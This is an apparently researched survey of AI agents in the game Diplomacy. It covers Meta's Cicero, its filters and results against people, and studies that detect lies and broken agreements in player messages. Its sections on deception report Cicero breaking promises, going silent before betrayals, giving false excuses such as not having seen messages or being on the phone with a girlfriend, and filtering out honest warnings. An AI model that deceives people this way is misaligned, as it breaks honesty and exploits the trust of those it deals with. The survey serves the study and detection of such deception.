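The nonsense filter combines 16 classifiers trained to distinguish human messages from altered ones. The researchers altered messages by, for example, swapping place names or having a weaker model fill in missing words without information about the board. Cicero rejects a message if any one classifier gives it a high enough probability of being altered.

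This rule is very cautious. On the 1,448 messages that Bakhtin and colleagues used to adjust the filter, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. Experts had labelled only 24% of the messages as nonsense, so about two thirds of the rejected messages were sensible. This was workable because Cicero could write another message, and the filter shortened the typical message by only 7.3%.

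The figures for the intent filter are less certain because the test set of 1,013 messages contained only 20 contradictions, of which the filter caught about 13.

Cicero's value filter makes the most direct use of a model of the listener. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicts how the listener's orders would change after reading it and calculates how well its own planned orders would then do. If Cicero is playing France, a message that tells England where France will attack should score badly because England would probably defend that province. When the best and worst scores differ enough, which happened about 15% of the time, Cicero discards the worst three messages and picks one of the others at random. Experts preferred the messages the filter kept over those it rejected 62% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

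Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, says in Dharna and colleagues that this filter sometimes made Cicero go silent. When Cicero planned to betray a player, its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and claimed not to have seen the player's message in time, which players frequently accepted the first time. Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The filter that Bakhtin and colleagues describe discards only three of eight messages, so other checks probably contributed to these silences.

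Some errors got past all the filters. In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. The Italian player, one of the researchers, pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

The filters and intents improved the messages, but simulated games don't show that they helped Cicero win. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% normally, 35.8% without the nonsense filters, and 35.5% without intents or any filters. The two versions with parts removed sent more messages, and the imitation agents responded to the number of messages much more than to their content. In human games, frequent friendly messages often accompany an alliance, so the imitation agents were friendlier to whoever wrote to them most. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents and filters made no clear difference.

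### Forty games against people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people. The players were anonymous and had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and no game went past the in-game year 1908.

To keep up with the speed of play, the researchers used a separate machine for each of Cicero's six conversations, because it took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. They also made it more talkative than the average player, because the top 5% of players on the site sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. Later, it started a conversation whenever its plan involved supporting another player or attacking a common enemy. It sent 5,277 messages in all, about 132 per game.

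Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. A high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average, so the 14.3% baseline is a fairer comparison, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

Nine of the 82 people had a higher average than Cicero, but six of them played only one game. Cicero came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than once, which put it in the top 10%. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, in which each participant's best three games counted.

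The site told users that it took part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't reveal until afterwards that Cicero had been in these games. In their earlier no-press experiments, some people had tried to identify the program to attack it. Brown told No Priors that the team had feared players would spot Cicero within about five games and spend the rest testing suspected bots. But no message during the games suggested anyone had noticed, and only one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped Cicero go unnoticed, since people in a hurry also make odd mistakes. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero no longer passed as human when players knew they might be facing a program.

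The researchers also checked whether talking changed Cicero's orders. They counted the support orders to or from Cicero that matched a move the other player made. They then repeated the count with the orders Cicero would have given before any messages that turn, and with the orders the silent agent Diplodocus-High would have given in its place.

| Source of the orders | Matching support orders for moves, per game |
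|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before that turn's messages | 2.1 |
| Cicero, after that turn's messages | 2.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 3.5 |

Conversation during a turn brought Cicero's orders closer to its partners', adding about one matching support every two games. Cicero still coordinated less than the human players it was beating.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

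Cicero predicts what a message's sender will do, based on the conversation and the sender's interests. That prediction is enough for it to reject a bad offer, such as England's demand for Kiel and Holland. It doesn't explicitly judge whether a message is a lie or form a separate belief that the sender is trying to deceive it.

Cicero also evaluates messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves. It can still discuss later turns, as it did when it played Austria in a test game and talked with its Italian ally about a long-term campaign against Turkey. But a model that imitates people generates the part of an intent that covers future turns, so Cicero can suggest a campaign without having calculated whether it would benefit from one.

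An intent lists moves, so it gives Cicero little control over messages that do anything other than propose moves. The planner can't decide to ask England a question to find out its plans, reveal a secret to win its trust, or explain why a French fleet is near the Channel. The language model may still write such messages because human players do. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, including moves by a third player or a particular tone of voice, but these would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

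Cicero doesn't consider how its messages will affect its relationships over the rest of the game. A French player might apologise to England because they will need each other in three years, or accept a worse deal now to keep England's goodwill. Cicero can send the same apology, but it doesn't calculate how much England's forgiveness would help it later. Its value function doesn't take messages as input, so it rates two positions equally if the board and recent orders are the same, even if England trusts France in one and has sworn revenge in the other.

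## Did Cicero win by talking, and was it honest?

Cicero outscored most of its human opponents while coordinating less than they did, so its conversations may not be why it won. Whether those conversations were honest is a separate question, because both honest and dishonest players can win through either tactics or negotiation.

### Taking away Cicero's voice

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the value of talk by removing it. In simulated games, they placed one version of Cicero among six imitation agents or six normal copies of Cicero.

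| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Imitation agents are friendly to anyone who messages them often, so the middle column is a poor guide to games with people. The last column is a better guide. Cicero lost about a quarter of its score when it could neither send nor receive messages while the other six players could still plan together. Sending extra messages made no clear difference.

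In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether the content of Cicero's messages mattered. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about moves got through. In the rest, the three copies sent random messages from old games, matched to the same powers and year.

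The moves-only condition did best, but it gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). The content of the messages therefore had no detectable effect, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest one. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The lack of a detectable effect doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the comparison was with random messages, not with an agent that ignored all messages.

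### Comparing messages with moves

Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with human players. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero filled the other seats. Across all the games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Negotiation lasted ten minutes a turn. The players knew they would face a program but not which powers it controlled.

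To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers translated messages into *abstract meaning representation*, a notation that records who does what to whom. Annotators labelled 8,878 passages from earlier human games, about half of which mentioned no move or agreement. The researchers then trained a program on these labels to translate new messages automatically.

The researchers also needed to know what players had planned before negotiating. People entered provisional orders before each negotiation, and the researchers took Cicero's from its intents. Let I be a player's initial orders, F their final orders, and m a move mentioned in a message.

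- A player breaks a commitment by agreeing to m when m is not in F.
- Another player persuades them by suggesting m when m is in F but was not in I.

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
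|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Some of this gap may exist because players distrusted a program, not because its arguments were worse. The measure also doesn't count a request as successful if the listener already planned to make that move, even though such a request can help two players coordinate, and Cicero tends to ask for moves that the listener is fairly likely to make. Nor is the measure proof that a suggestion changed the listener's mind, since a third player might have made the same suggestion.

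The figures for broken commitments are weaker evidence. Experts checked 4,792 messages, of which the detector had flagged 39. Only 20 of those were real broken commitments, and the detector had missed another eight. In one false alarm, Italy said it would retreat to Budapest if another player drove its unit out of Serbia, and the detector classified this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also can't recognise a betrayed alliance if nobody named a specific move.

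Cicero's low rate of broken commitments per message partly reflects how much it wrote. It sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with 107 for people, and many messages contain no promise. The detector flagged nearly as many broken commitments per seat for Cicero (about 1.3) as for people (about 1.4).

### What the human players noticed

People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, but only 7.1% of those from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence of how honest Cicero was, because the players were poor at spotting lies. They labelled 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients caught only five of them.

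Players also lied more often to Cicero than to people. They labelled 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

The researchers measured how well people recognised Cicero with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a person's Cicero guesses that were correct with the share of Ciceros that person identified. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so a player who called every opponent Cicero would have scored about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure. The final score is therefore weak evidence that players could tell Cicero from people.

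In a survey after the games, participants agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, and in 17% that the AI players did. They agreed in only 14% of responses that talking with the AI players was enjoyable.

### What the victories show

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Each Cicero seat won about 20% of the time, while each human seat won at most 6%. The gap in supply centres was widest for Austria, where Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 and humans with 1.0, and for Turkey, where the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. The averages were almost equal for Italy, at 4.1 for Cicero and 3.9 for humans.

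Cicero was less persuasive than the people it beat, so superior persuasion probably doesn't explain its lead. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it relied on strategy. However, their design can't show how much talking contributed, because Cicero had its full tactical strength and language ability in every game with people. The human players were also outnumbered by copies of Cicero and had to read far more messages than they wrote.

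A better test would keep Cicero's tactics but restrict its messages in games with people. The researchers planned five to ten such games, in which Cicero could send little beyond information about moves. The opposite test would give Cicero's language model to a weaker planner.

Until someone runs those tests, the best available comparison is with games played without messages. Diplodocus-High, which uses similar planning methods, averaged 27% against people in its no-press tournament, close to Cicero's 25.8% in games with messages. The comparison is rough because the players and conditions differed. Still, it suggests that good tactics can produce a lead of this size without conversation. Cicero probably needed to talk in full-press games to avoid being left out of other players' plans, but its tactics probably account for most of its advantage.

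### The charge of deception

Peter Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and rejected the claim that it was "largely honest and helpful". In *AI Deception*, they call it "an expert liar" and cite four main episodes:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and after England had accepted this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
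- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

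Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's designers, wrote in 2022 that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". In a Reddit question-and-answer session that December, the team said through its account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero might not follow through on a discussion because it had changed its mind, but that it did not intentionally lie.

Their account fits Cicero's basic design, although its filters missed some contradictions and it didn't calculate its plans for later turns. Bakhtin and colleagues also describe two other ways a message could depart from the plan:

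- A new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine that was writing to England, so a message to England could rest on a slightly outdated plan.
- The researchers removed probable lies only from the data for the model that labelled intents. The model that wrote the messages could still learn excuses and false promises from people.

According to *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta's later statement to the news agency AFP did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions. The company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the work in its products. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* presents the opposing view that treating game-playing systems as harmless is short-sighted, because their capabilities could contribute to deceptive products. This dispute is about the risks of the research and does not settle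 whether Cicero deceived its opponents.

### One promise under three definitions

People who call a player deceptive may mean that it said something false, that it said something it knew was false at the time, or that it made a promise and later broke it. The North Sea episode shows why the choice of definition matters.

Cicero, playing France, told England that it would defend England against an invasion of the North Sea. It also told Germany that it was ready to join the invasion. If it then joined, its statement to England was false, whatever it was planning when it wrote the message.

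Defining a lie as a statement known to be false when made requires some way to decide what a program knows. For a promise about moves, the obvious evidence is the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote the message. If those orders included the invasion, Cicero was promising England the opposite of what it planned.

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. The sequence supports their charge of premeditated deception but doesn't prove it. The agreement with Germany was itself only a message, and Cicero could have dropped the invasion plan before writing to England and returned to it later. If the promise to England concerned a later turn, Cicero may not yet have calculated a plan that contradicted it. The transcript alone can't settle this, but a record of Cicero's intent when it wrote to England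 could.

This definition clearly applies if the attack went ahead. Cicero had promised to defend England, so helping to attack it would break that promise, even if Cicero had fully planned to keep it at first.

The same definitions give different results for the other episodes.

| Episode | False statement | Known to be false when made | Promise dropped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending England in the North Sea | Yes, if France attacked | Likely, but not proven | Yes, if France attacked |
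| Keeping an area free of units | Not established | Not established | Yes, if France attacked |
| Austria's agreement with Russia | Not established | Not established | Yes |
| The girlfriend on the phone | Yes | Unclear | No promise |

For the two middle agreements, "not established" means that Cicero may have been describing its real plans when it agreed. The phone call excuse was false, but it did not contradict a plan, because Cicero's intents contain only moves. Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed that the language model invented details about its personal life. It did so because people often discuss their own lives during games. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, but some inventions still appeared.

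Park and colleagues define deception more broadly, as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without knowing or intending anything. Cicero's value filter makes the charge of deception more plausible, since it can reject a message that would warn England of an attack and keep one that leaves England unprepared. The filter can therefore favour misleading messages even if nobody programmed Cicero to lie.

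A few selected episodes can show that Cicero sometimes deceives people, but not how often. The counts from Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that it broke specific commitments about as often as people did, per player per game. Cicero could still be "largely honest" if most of its messages were accurate, but this rate doesn't make it unusually honest for a Diplomacy player.

### Silence and convenient excuses

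Players can also mislead one another by saying nothing, as Cicero did when it went silent before a betrayal. Markus Zijlstra, who described those silences in Dharna and colleagues' paper, adds that Cicero sometimes stopped replying when an ally rejected its preferred plan and suggested a worse one. The ally might reasonably assume that they still had a deal, or that Cicero was busy.

This kind of silence contains no false statement and breaks no promise unless Cicero and its ally had already agreed on something. It can still leave the ally with a false belief that benefits Cicero, and if that happened systematically, it would count as deception under Park and colleagues' broader definition. Zijlstra sees a strategic reason to avoid outright lies, since each one makes the victim less likely to trust the liar again. Silence carries less of that risk because the victim can't point to a lie.

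Cicero's usual apology on the next turn, that it hadn't seen the player's message in time, is harder to defend. Zijlstra says players who accepted the apology often kept working with Cicero, which by then had a much better position.

This excuse may occasionally have been true, because a message could arrive just before the deadline. But it was false when Cicero had received the message, planned around it and rejected its own honest replies. Cicero had no access to the real reason for its ten-minute absence, but it did have evidence against this excuse, because the language model's input included the earlier conversation. Zijlstra's account doesn't show how often the excuse was false, but comparing the apologies with the messages' arrival times would.

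## Can a machine tell from messages who is allied and who is lying?

A player can do well at Diplomacy without being good at spotting lies. Cicero outscored most people although it never classified messages as lies, and the human players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* rarely caught one another's lies. Several groups of researchers have studied how to read intentions as a separate task, using records of games between people to test whether a program can tell from the messages who will keep an alliance or who is lying.

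### Friendships that ended in betrayal

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They used the players' orders to decide who was friends. Supporting another player's unit counted as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting their enemy counted as hostile. Two players had a stable friendship if they had helped each other over at least three seasons. If the friendship then ended in at least two hostile acts, whoever attacked first counted as the betrayer.

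A friendship was about five times as likely to turn hostile as a hostile pair was to become friends. Friendships two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten seasons or more. To keep the program from relying on a friendship's age, the researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They gave the program only features of the wording, such as how polite or positive a message was, and no information about the map.

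The program had to predict from one season of friendly messages whether a friendship would end in betrayal. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing that the friendship would last. Players who later betrayed an ally tended to write more positively than their victims and to write less about future plans. In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign and Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria then invaded Germany. But cheerfulness is a weak clue, because loyal allies write cheerful messages too.

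Niculae and colleagues say that their program did better than the victims, who performed at chance level. The study's design guarantees this, because every victim was still helping the betrayer just before the attack, and a player who saw a betrayal coming and struck first would have counted as the betrayer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well people usually judge their allies.

### Lies that players marked themselves

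Orders can show that a player attacked a friend, but not whether the player had been lying, since people also change their minds. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues asked the players. In 12 games with 17,289 messages, senders marked which of their messages were lies, and recipients marked which ones they suspected were lies.

Senders marked 842 messages, or 4.9%, as lies. A program that called every message truthful would be about 95% accurate without catching any lies. Researchers instead report *precision*, the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and *recall*, the share of lies that get flagged. The *F1 score*, the most common F-score, combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

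The recipients caught 20.3% of the lies, and only 25.2% of their suspicions were correct. Peskov and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text in sequence, to do the same task. When it was also given the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players, it caught 17.1% of the lies, and 26.3% of the messages it flagged were lies, so it did about as well as the recipients.

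Many lies have no direct connection to a move. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted the lies in Peskov's dataset by keyword and found that about a third used words such as "support" or "attack". More than half fitted none of their categories. *PU-Lie* (2025), another study of these games, gives the example of a person playing Italy who falsely claims to have told the truth all game, which nobody can check against Italy's next orders.

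*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested general language models on 915 messages from one of the games, giving them a description of the board along with each conversation. GPT-4 alone had an F1 score of about 0.22, below the recipients' 0.25 and the LSTM's 0.32. The score rose to about 0.30 when GPT-3 made a first guess and GPT-4 criticised and then revised it, without either model having the answers. GPT-4's criticism also led to better revisions than criticism from any of three expert players. The tests date from 2023, and a single game is a small sample.

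### Finding an agreement in a conversation

Besides recognising lies, a program must find the agreements that players reach if it is to work out who is allied. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues built a method for this in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025). They took 140 games from webDiplomacy and labelled five by hand. For each pair of players, they asked whether the two had agreed on a particular unit's next move. The players had agreed in only 444 of 16,962 cases (2.6%).

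In one of their examples, Italy and Austria discuss an Italian fleet in the Ionian Sea. The method works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o lists the provinces that the players mention, including the Eastern Mediterranean.
2. Cicero's intent model, which predicts orders from conversations, predicts the fleet's move with and without this turn's messages.
3. A small classifier compares the two predictions. If the messages make a move to the Eastern Mediterranean much more likely, this is evidence of an agreement.

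The method ignores a unit if the two powers are too far apart to cooperate or if nobody mentions the provinces involved in its move. This stops unrelated conversation from causing false alarms.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Intent model and classifier, without GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Combined method | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

All three methods found a little under half of the agreements. The combined method made far fewer false reports, but more than a third of the agreements it reported still weren't real. Players often hint at a deal or drop an idea halfway through a conversation, which makes agreements hard to identify.

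### Predicting who will keep it

Kulkarni and colleagues next estimated whether both sides would keep an agreement. They drew on *hypergame theory*, which studies games in which each player has a different and possibly mistaken view of the situation. For example, Italy may have to judge Austria's promise without knowing that Austria has made a secret deal with Turkey.

For Italy, the score of an agreement is

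w<sub>Italy</sub> = V<sub>Italy</sub> × B<sub>Italy</sub>,

where V<sub>Italy</sub> is the value to Italy of the position likely to result if both sides keep the agreement, and B<sub>Italy</sub> is Italy's estimate of the chance that Austria will keep it. The program calculates V with Cicero's models of moves and positions, and B with the intent model, which reads only the messages between Italy and Austria. It does the same for Austria and multiplies the two scores. The result is the agreement's *rationalizability score*.

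Suppose Austria has agreed to move an army from Serbia to Bulgaria while the Italian fleet sails to the Eastern Mediterranean, so that both threaten Turkey. The invented numbers below compare this agreement with an alternative in which the Austrian army stays in Serbia.

| Austrian army | V<sub>Italy</sub> | B<sub>Italy</sub> | V<sub>Austria</sub> | B<sub>Austria</sub> | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
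| Moves to Bulgaria | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.026 |
| Stays in Serbia | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.007 |

The agreement ranks above the alternative mainly because Italy has good reason to think Austria will move. If Austria's messages or interests suggested that its army would not move, B<sub>Italy</sub> would fall and the alternative could rank higher.

To test the score, the researchers ranked each real agreement against alternatives with different orders for the same units. They used *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages values of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If the score is useful, agreements that players kept should rank near the top, and those they broke should rank lower.

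| Ranking method | Agreements kept | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the position alone | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Rationalizability score, counting only first places | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Rationalizability score, counting the top five places | 0.83 | 0.34 |

The value of the position alone did not distinguish kept agreements from broken ones. The full score did much better, ranking 74% of the kept agreements first but only 26% of the broken ones.

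Across the 140 games, the method detected 11,008 agreements, and players made the agreed move in 8,344 of them, or 76%. At that rate, an agreement that ranked first would have about a 90% chance of being kept, and any other agreement about a 52% chance. A player could use this to decide which promises to rely on. But some detected agreements were false reports, so a "broken" agreement may be one the players never made. The intent model also learned from games on the same website, so it may have already seen some of these games.

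### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for lies by asking what each side would gain or lose if an offer were honest and if it were a lie. This is *counterfactual* reasoning, because it compares outcomes that may never happen. Their detector, CTRL-D, translates a message into proposed moves using abstract meaning representation, the notation they had used to study Cicero. It then uses Cicero's value function to estimate the value of different outcomes.

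In one example, Turkey is threatening Austria's unit in Serbia, so Austria asks Italy to support it. Italy could attack Vienna instead. Austria might also be planning to use the opportunity to attack Trieste. The detector calculates three quantities from u<sub>I</sub> and u<sub>A</sub>, the expected future scores of Italy and Austria.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bait: what Italy gains by accepting an honest offer | u<sub>I</sub>(Italy supports, Austria holds) − u<sub>I</sub>(Italy attacks Vienna, Austria holds) | 0.054 |
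| Switch: what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria betrays it | u<sub>I</sub>(Italy supports, Austria holds) − u<sub>I</sub>(Italy supports, Austria attacks Trieste) | 0.102 |
| Edge: what Austria gains if Italy falls for the trick | u<sub>A</sub>(Italy supports, Austria attacks Trieste) − u<sub>A</sub>(Italy attacks Vienna, Austria attacks Trieste) | 0.011 |

All three are positive, so the offer is tempting, dangerous and useful to a dishonest Austria. An honest request for help can have the same features, so CTRL-D combines the three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording, produced by the language model BERT. A classifier trained on some of Peskov's messages then judges whether the message is a lie.

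The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from Peskov's games, 80 of which were lies. For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge the same messages. They also gave Llama the board and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama, judging directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
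| Llama, comparing the message with the predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama, with bait, switch and edge | 8.1% | 57.5% |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |

When Llama judged directly, it called 45.5% of all messages lies, including 412 truthful ones. Flagging as many messages at random would have given a precision of 8% and a recall of 45.5%, so Llama was only slightly better than chance. Llama tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves.

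CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, and 19 were lies. It caught about the same share of lies as the human recipients did, but with almost no false accusations. Because it flagged so few messages, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%, rather than the measured 95%. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so the classifier may have learned the habits of particular players.

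The one false alarm shows why incentives can mislead. Germany told Russia that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, and promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia. Germany kept that promise, though it could have gained by breaking it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the detectors on messages from Meta's much larger webDiplomacy dataset. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 72.7%. Llama, when it compared messages with predicted orders, flagged 6.6% with a precision of 28.2%. For every 1,000 messages, CTRL-D found about 10 real deceptions and raised four false alarms, while Llama found about 19 and raised 47 false alarms. CTRL-D is the better choice for a player who wants to act on a warning, but it misses some deceptions that Llama catches.

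### How much the board adds

Incentives on the board are poor evidence of intention on their own, because Diplomacy constantly gives players chances to profit from a lie and they usually don't take them. In Kulkarni and colleagues' test, the value of the position couldn't distinguish kept agreements from broken ones. In preliminary experiments by Wongkamjan and colleagues, a rule that flagged an offer whenever bait, switch and edge were all high had a precision of only 14.0%.

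The 57% accuracy in Niculae and colleagues' study suggests that wording alone is weak evidence too. The best results came from methods that combined wording with incentives, but these experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the board. Kulkarni and colleagues compared their full score with value alone, but not with the intent model's reading of the conversation alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues didn't report a text-only version of CTRL-D.

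Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal it could evaluate, and it had mistranslated the other 20. When the researchers corrected those 20 translations by hand, CTRL-D could calculate the incentives properly and caught five more lies, which raised recall from 23.8% to 30.0%. But they corrected only messages they knew were lies, so the test can't show whether better translations would also cause more false alarms. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, raised recall further, to 41.3%, but precision fell to 76.7%. The incentive calculations stayed the same, so this change came entirely from a different reading of the text.

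Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026, which may be able to infer more from the same messages. These models may also need to see more of the conversation. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) found that earlier dialogue helped a language model detect lies in a game with hidden roles, but didn't help smaller text classifiers. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that models built for step-by-step reasoning were often much better at deceiving others than at noticing deception.

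## How well do general language models play Diplomacy?

Cicero depended on tens of thousands of human Diplomacy games and on a planner that Meta built for it. By 2025, general language models could play full-press Diplomacy with no training in the game. They play through a *harness*, software that describes the game to the model, passes on its messages and turns its output into legal moves. Their opponents have mostly been other programs, so their results aren't directly comparable with Cicero's record against people.

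### How the board becomes text

In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues present a harness that works with almost any language model. Even a model with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, can use it to finish a game. Each turn, the model receives the following information:

- the position of every unit and the owner of every supply centre
- the provinces next to each of its own units, with routes to the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres it doesn't own
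- every order its units can legally give
- the orders from earlier turns and their results
- its goals, its private diary, and its label for each rival: enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally

All seven models write their messages at the same time, either to particular players or to everyone. They update their labels after each round of negotiation and then submit orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again. If the second attempt also fails, the unit holds.

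The harness therefore handles much of the board analysis, so the model doesn't have to work out which units are close enough to threaten it or what the rules allow. In one published example, the text for an Italian army in Venice states that the Austrian fleet in neighboring Trieste could support or contest moves. The diary also means the model doesn't have to reconstruct its plans from old messages, and the labels require it to assess every rival.

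But the model has to judge for itself whether a promise is sincere, predict the other players' orders, and estimate how well a plan will turn out. Cicero's planner did the last two. The harness's labels record only how a player regards its rivals. France has no label for what England thinks France is planning, so the model has to do any second-order reasoning unprompted.

The published example of this help contains mistakes. It lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, which it isn't, and sends the Italian army to Vienna through Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. If the prompts in real games contained similar mistakes, they could have led a model to waste moves.

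### Twenty games as France

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other powers. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games stopped after 1925 if nobody had won. The prompts gave little advice on how to play.

A model's score is the number of years it survives, plus its final number of centres, plus a bonus for winning early. Counting years from 1900, this gives:

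| Result for France | Score |
|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with 10 centres | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Wins in 1920 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 |

The next table shows some of the results beside each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
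| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Gemma's average score is about what France would get for surviving with four centres, one more than it starts with. The average for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, is equivalent to surviving with 16.

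Across 12 models, the correlation between Chatbot Arena ratings and Diplomacy scores was 0.65. General ability, as Chatbot Arena measures it, therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores (0.65 squared). Models with almost the same rating can still score very differently. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored nearly six points more than GPT-4.1 nano. The ranges for the top models overlap, so 20 games each weren't enough to show which was best.

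The models also made many basic mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, even though the prompt listed every legal one. If a player with ten units gets each order wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right on only 35% of turns. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), an article by Duffy for Every, the media company that launched the project, reports that o3's errors hardly increased as its armies grew, while smaller models made many more.

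These scores measure how well a model exploits six weak opponents from one starting position. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future tests cover all seven powers and include human players.

### Playing with and without messages

The researchers used the labels to measure how other players felt about France. Players usually grow more hostile to a power as it expands, so the researchers compared models with armies of the same size. Of the two highest scorers, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much less popular.

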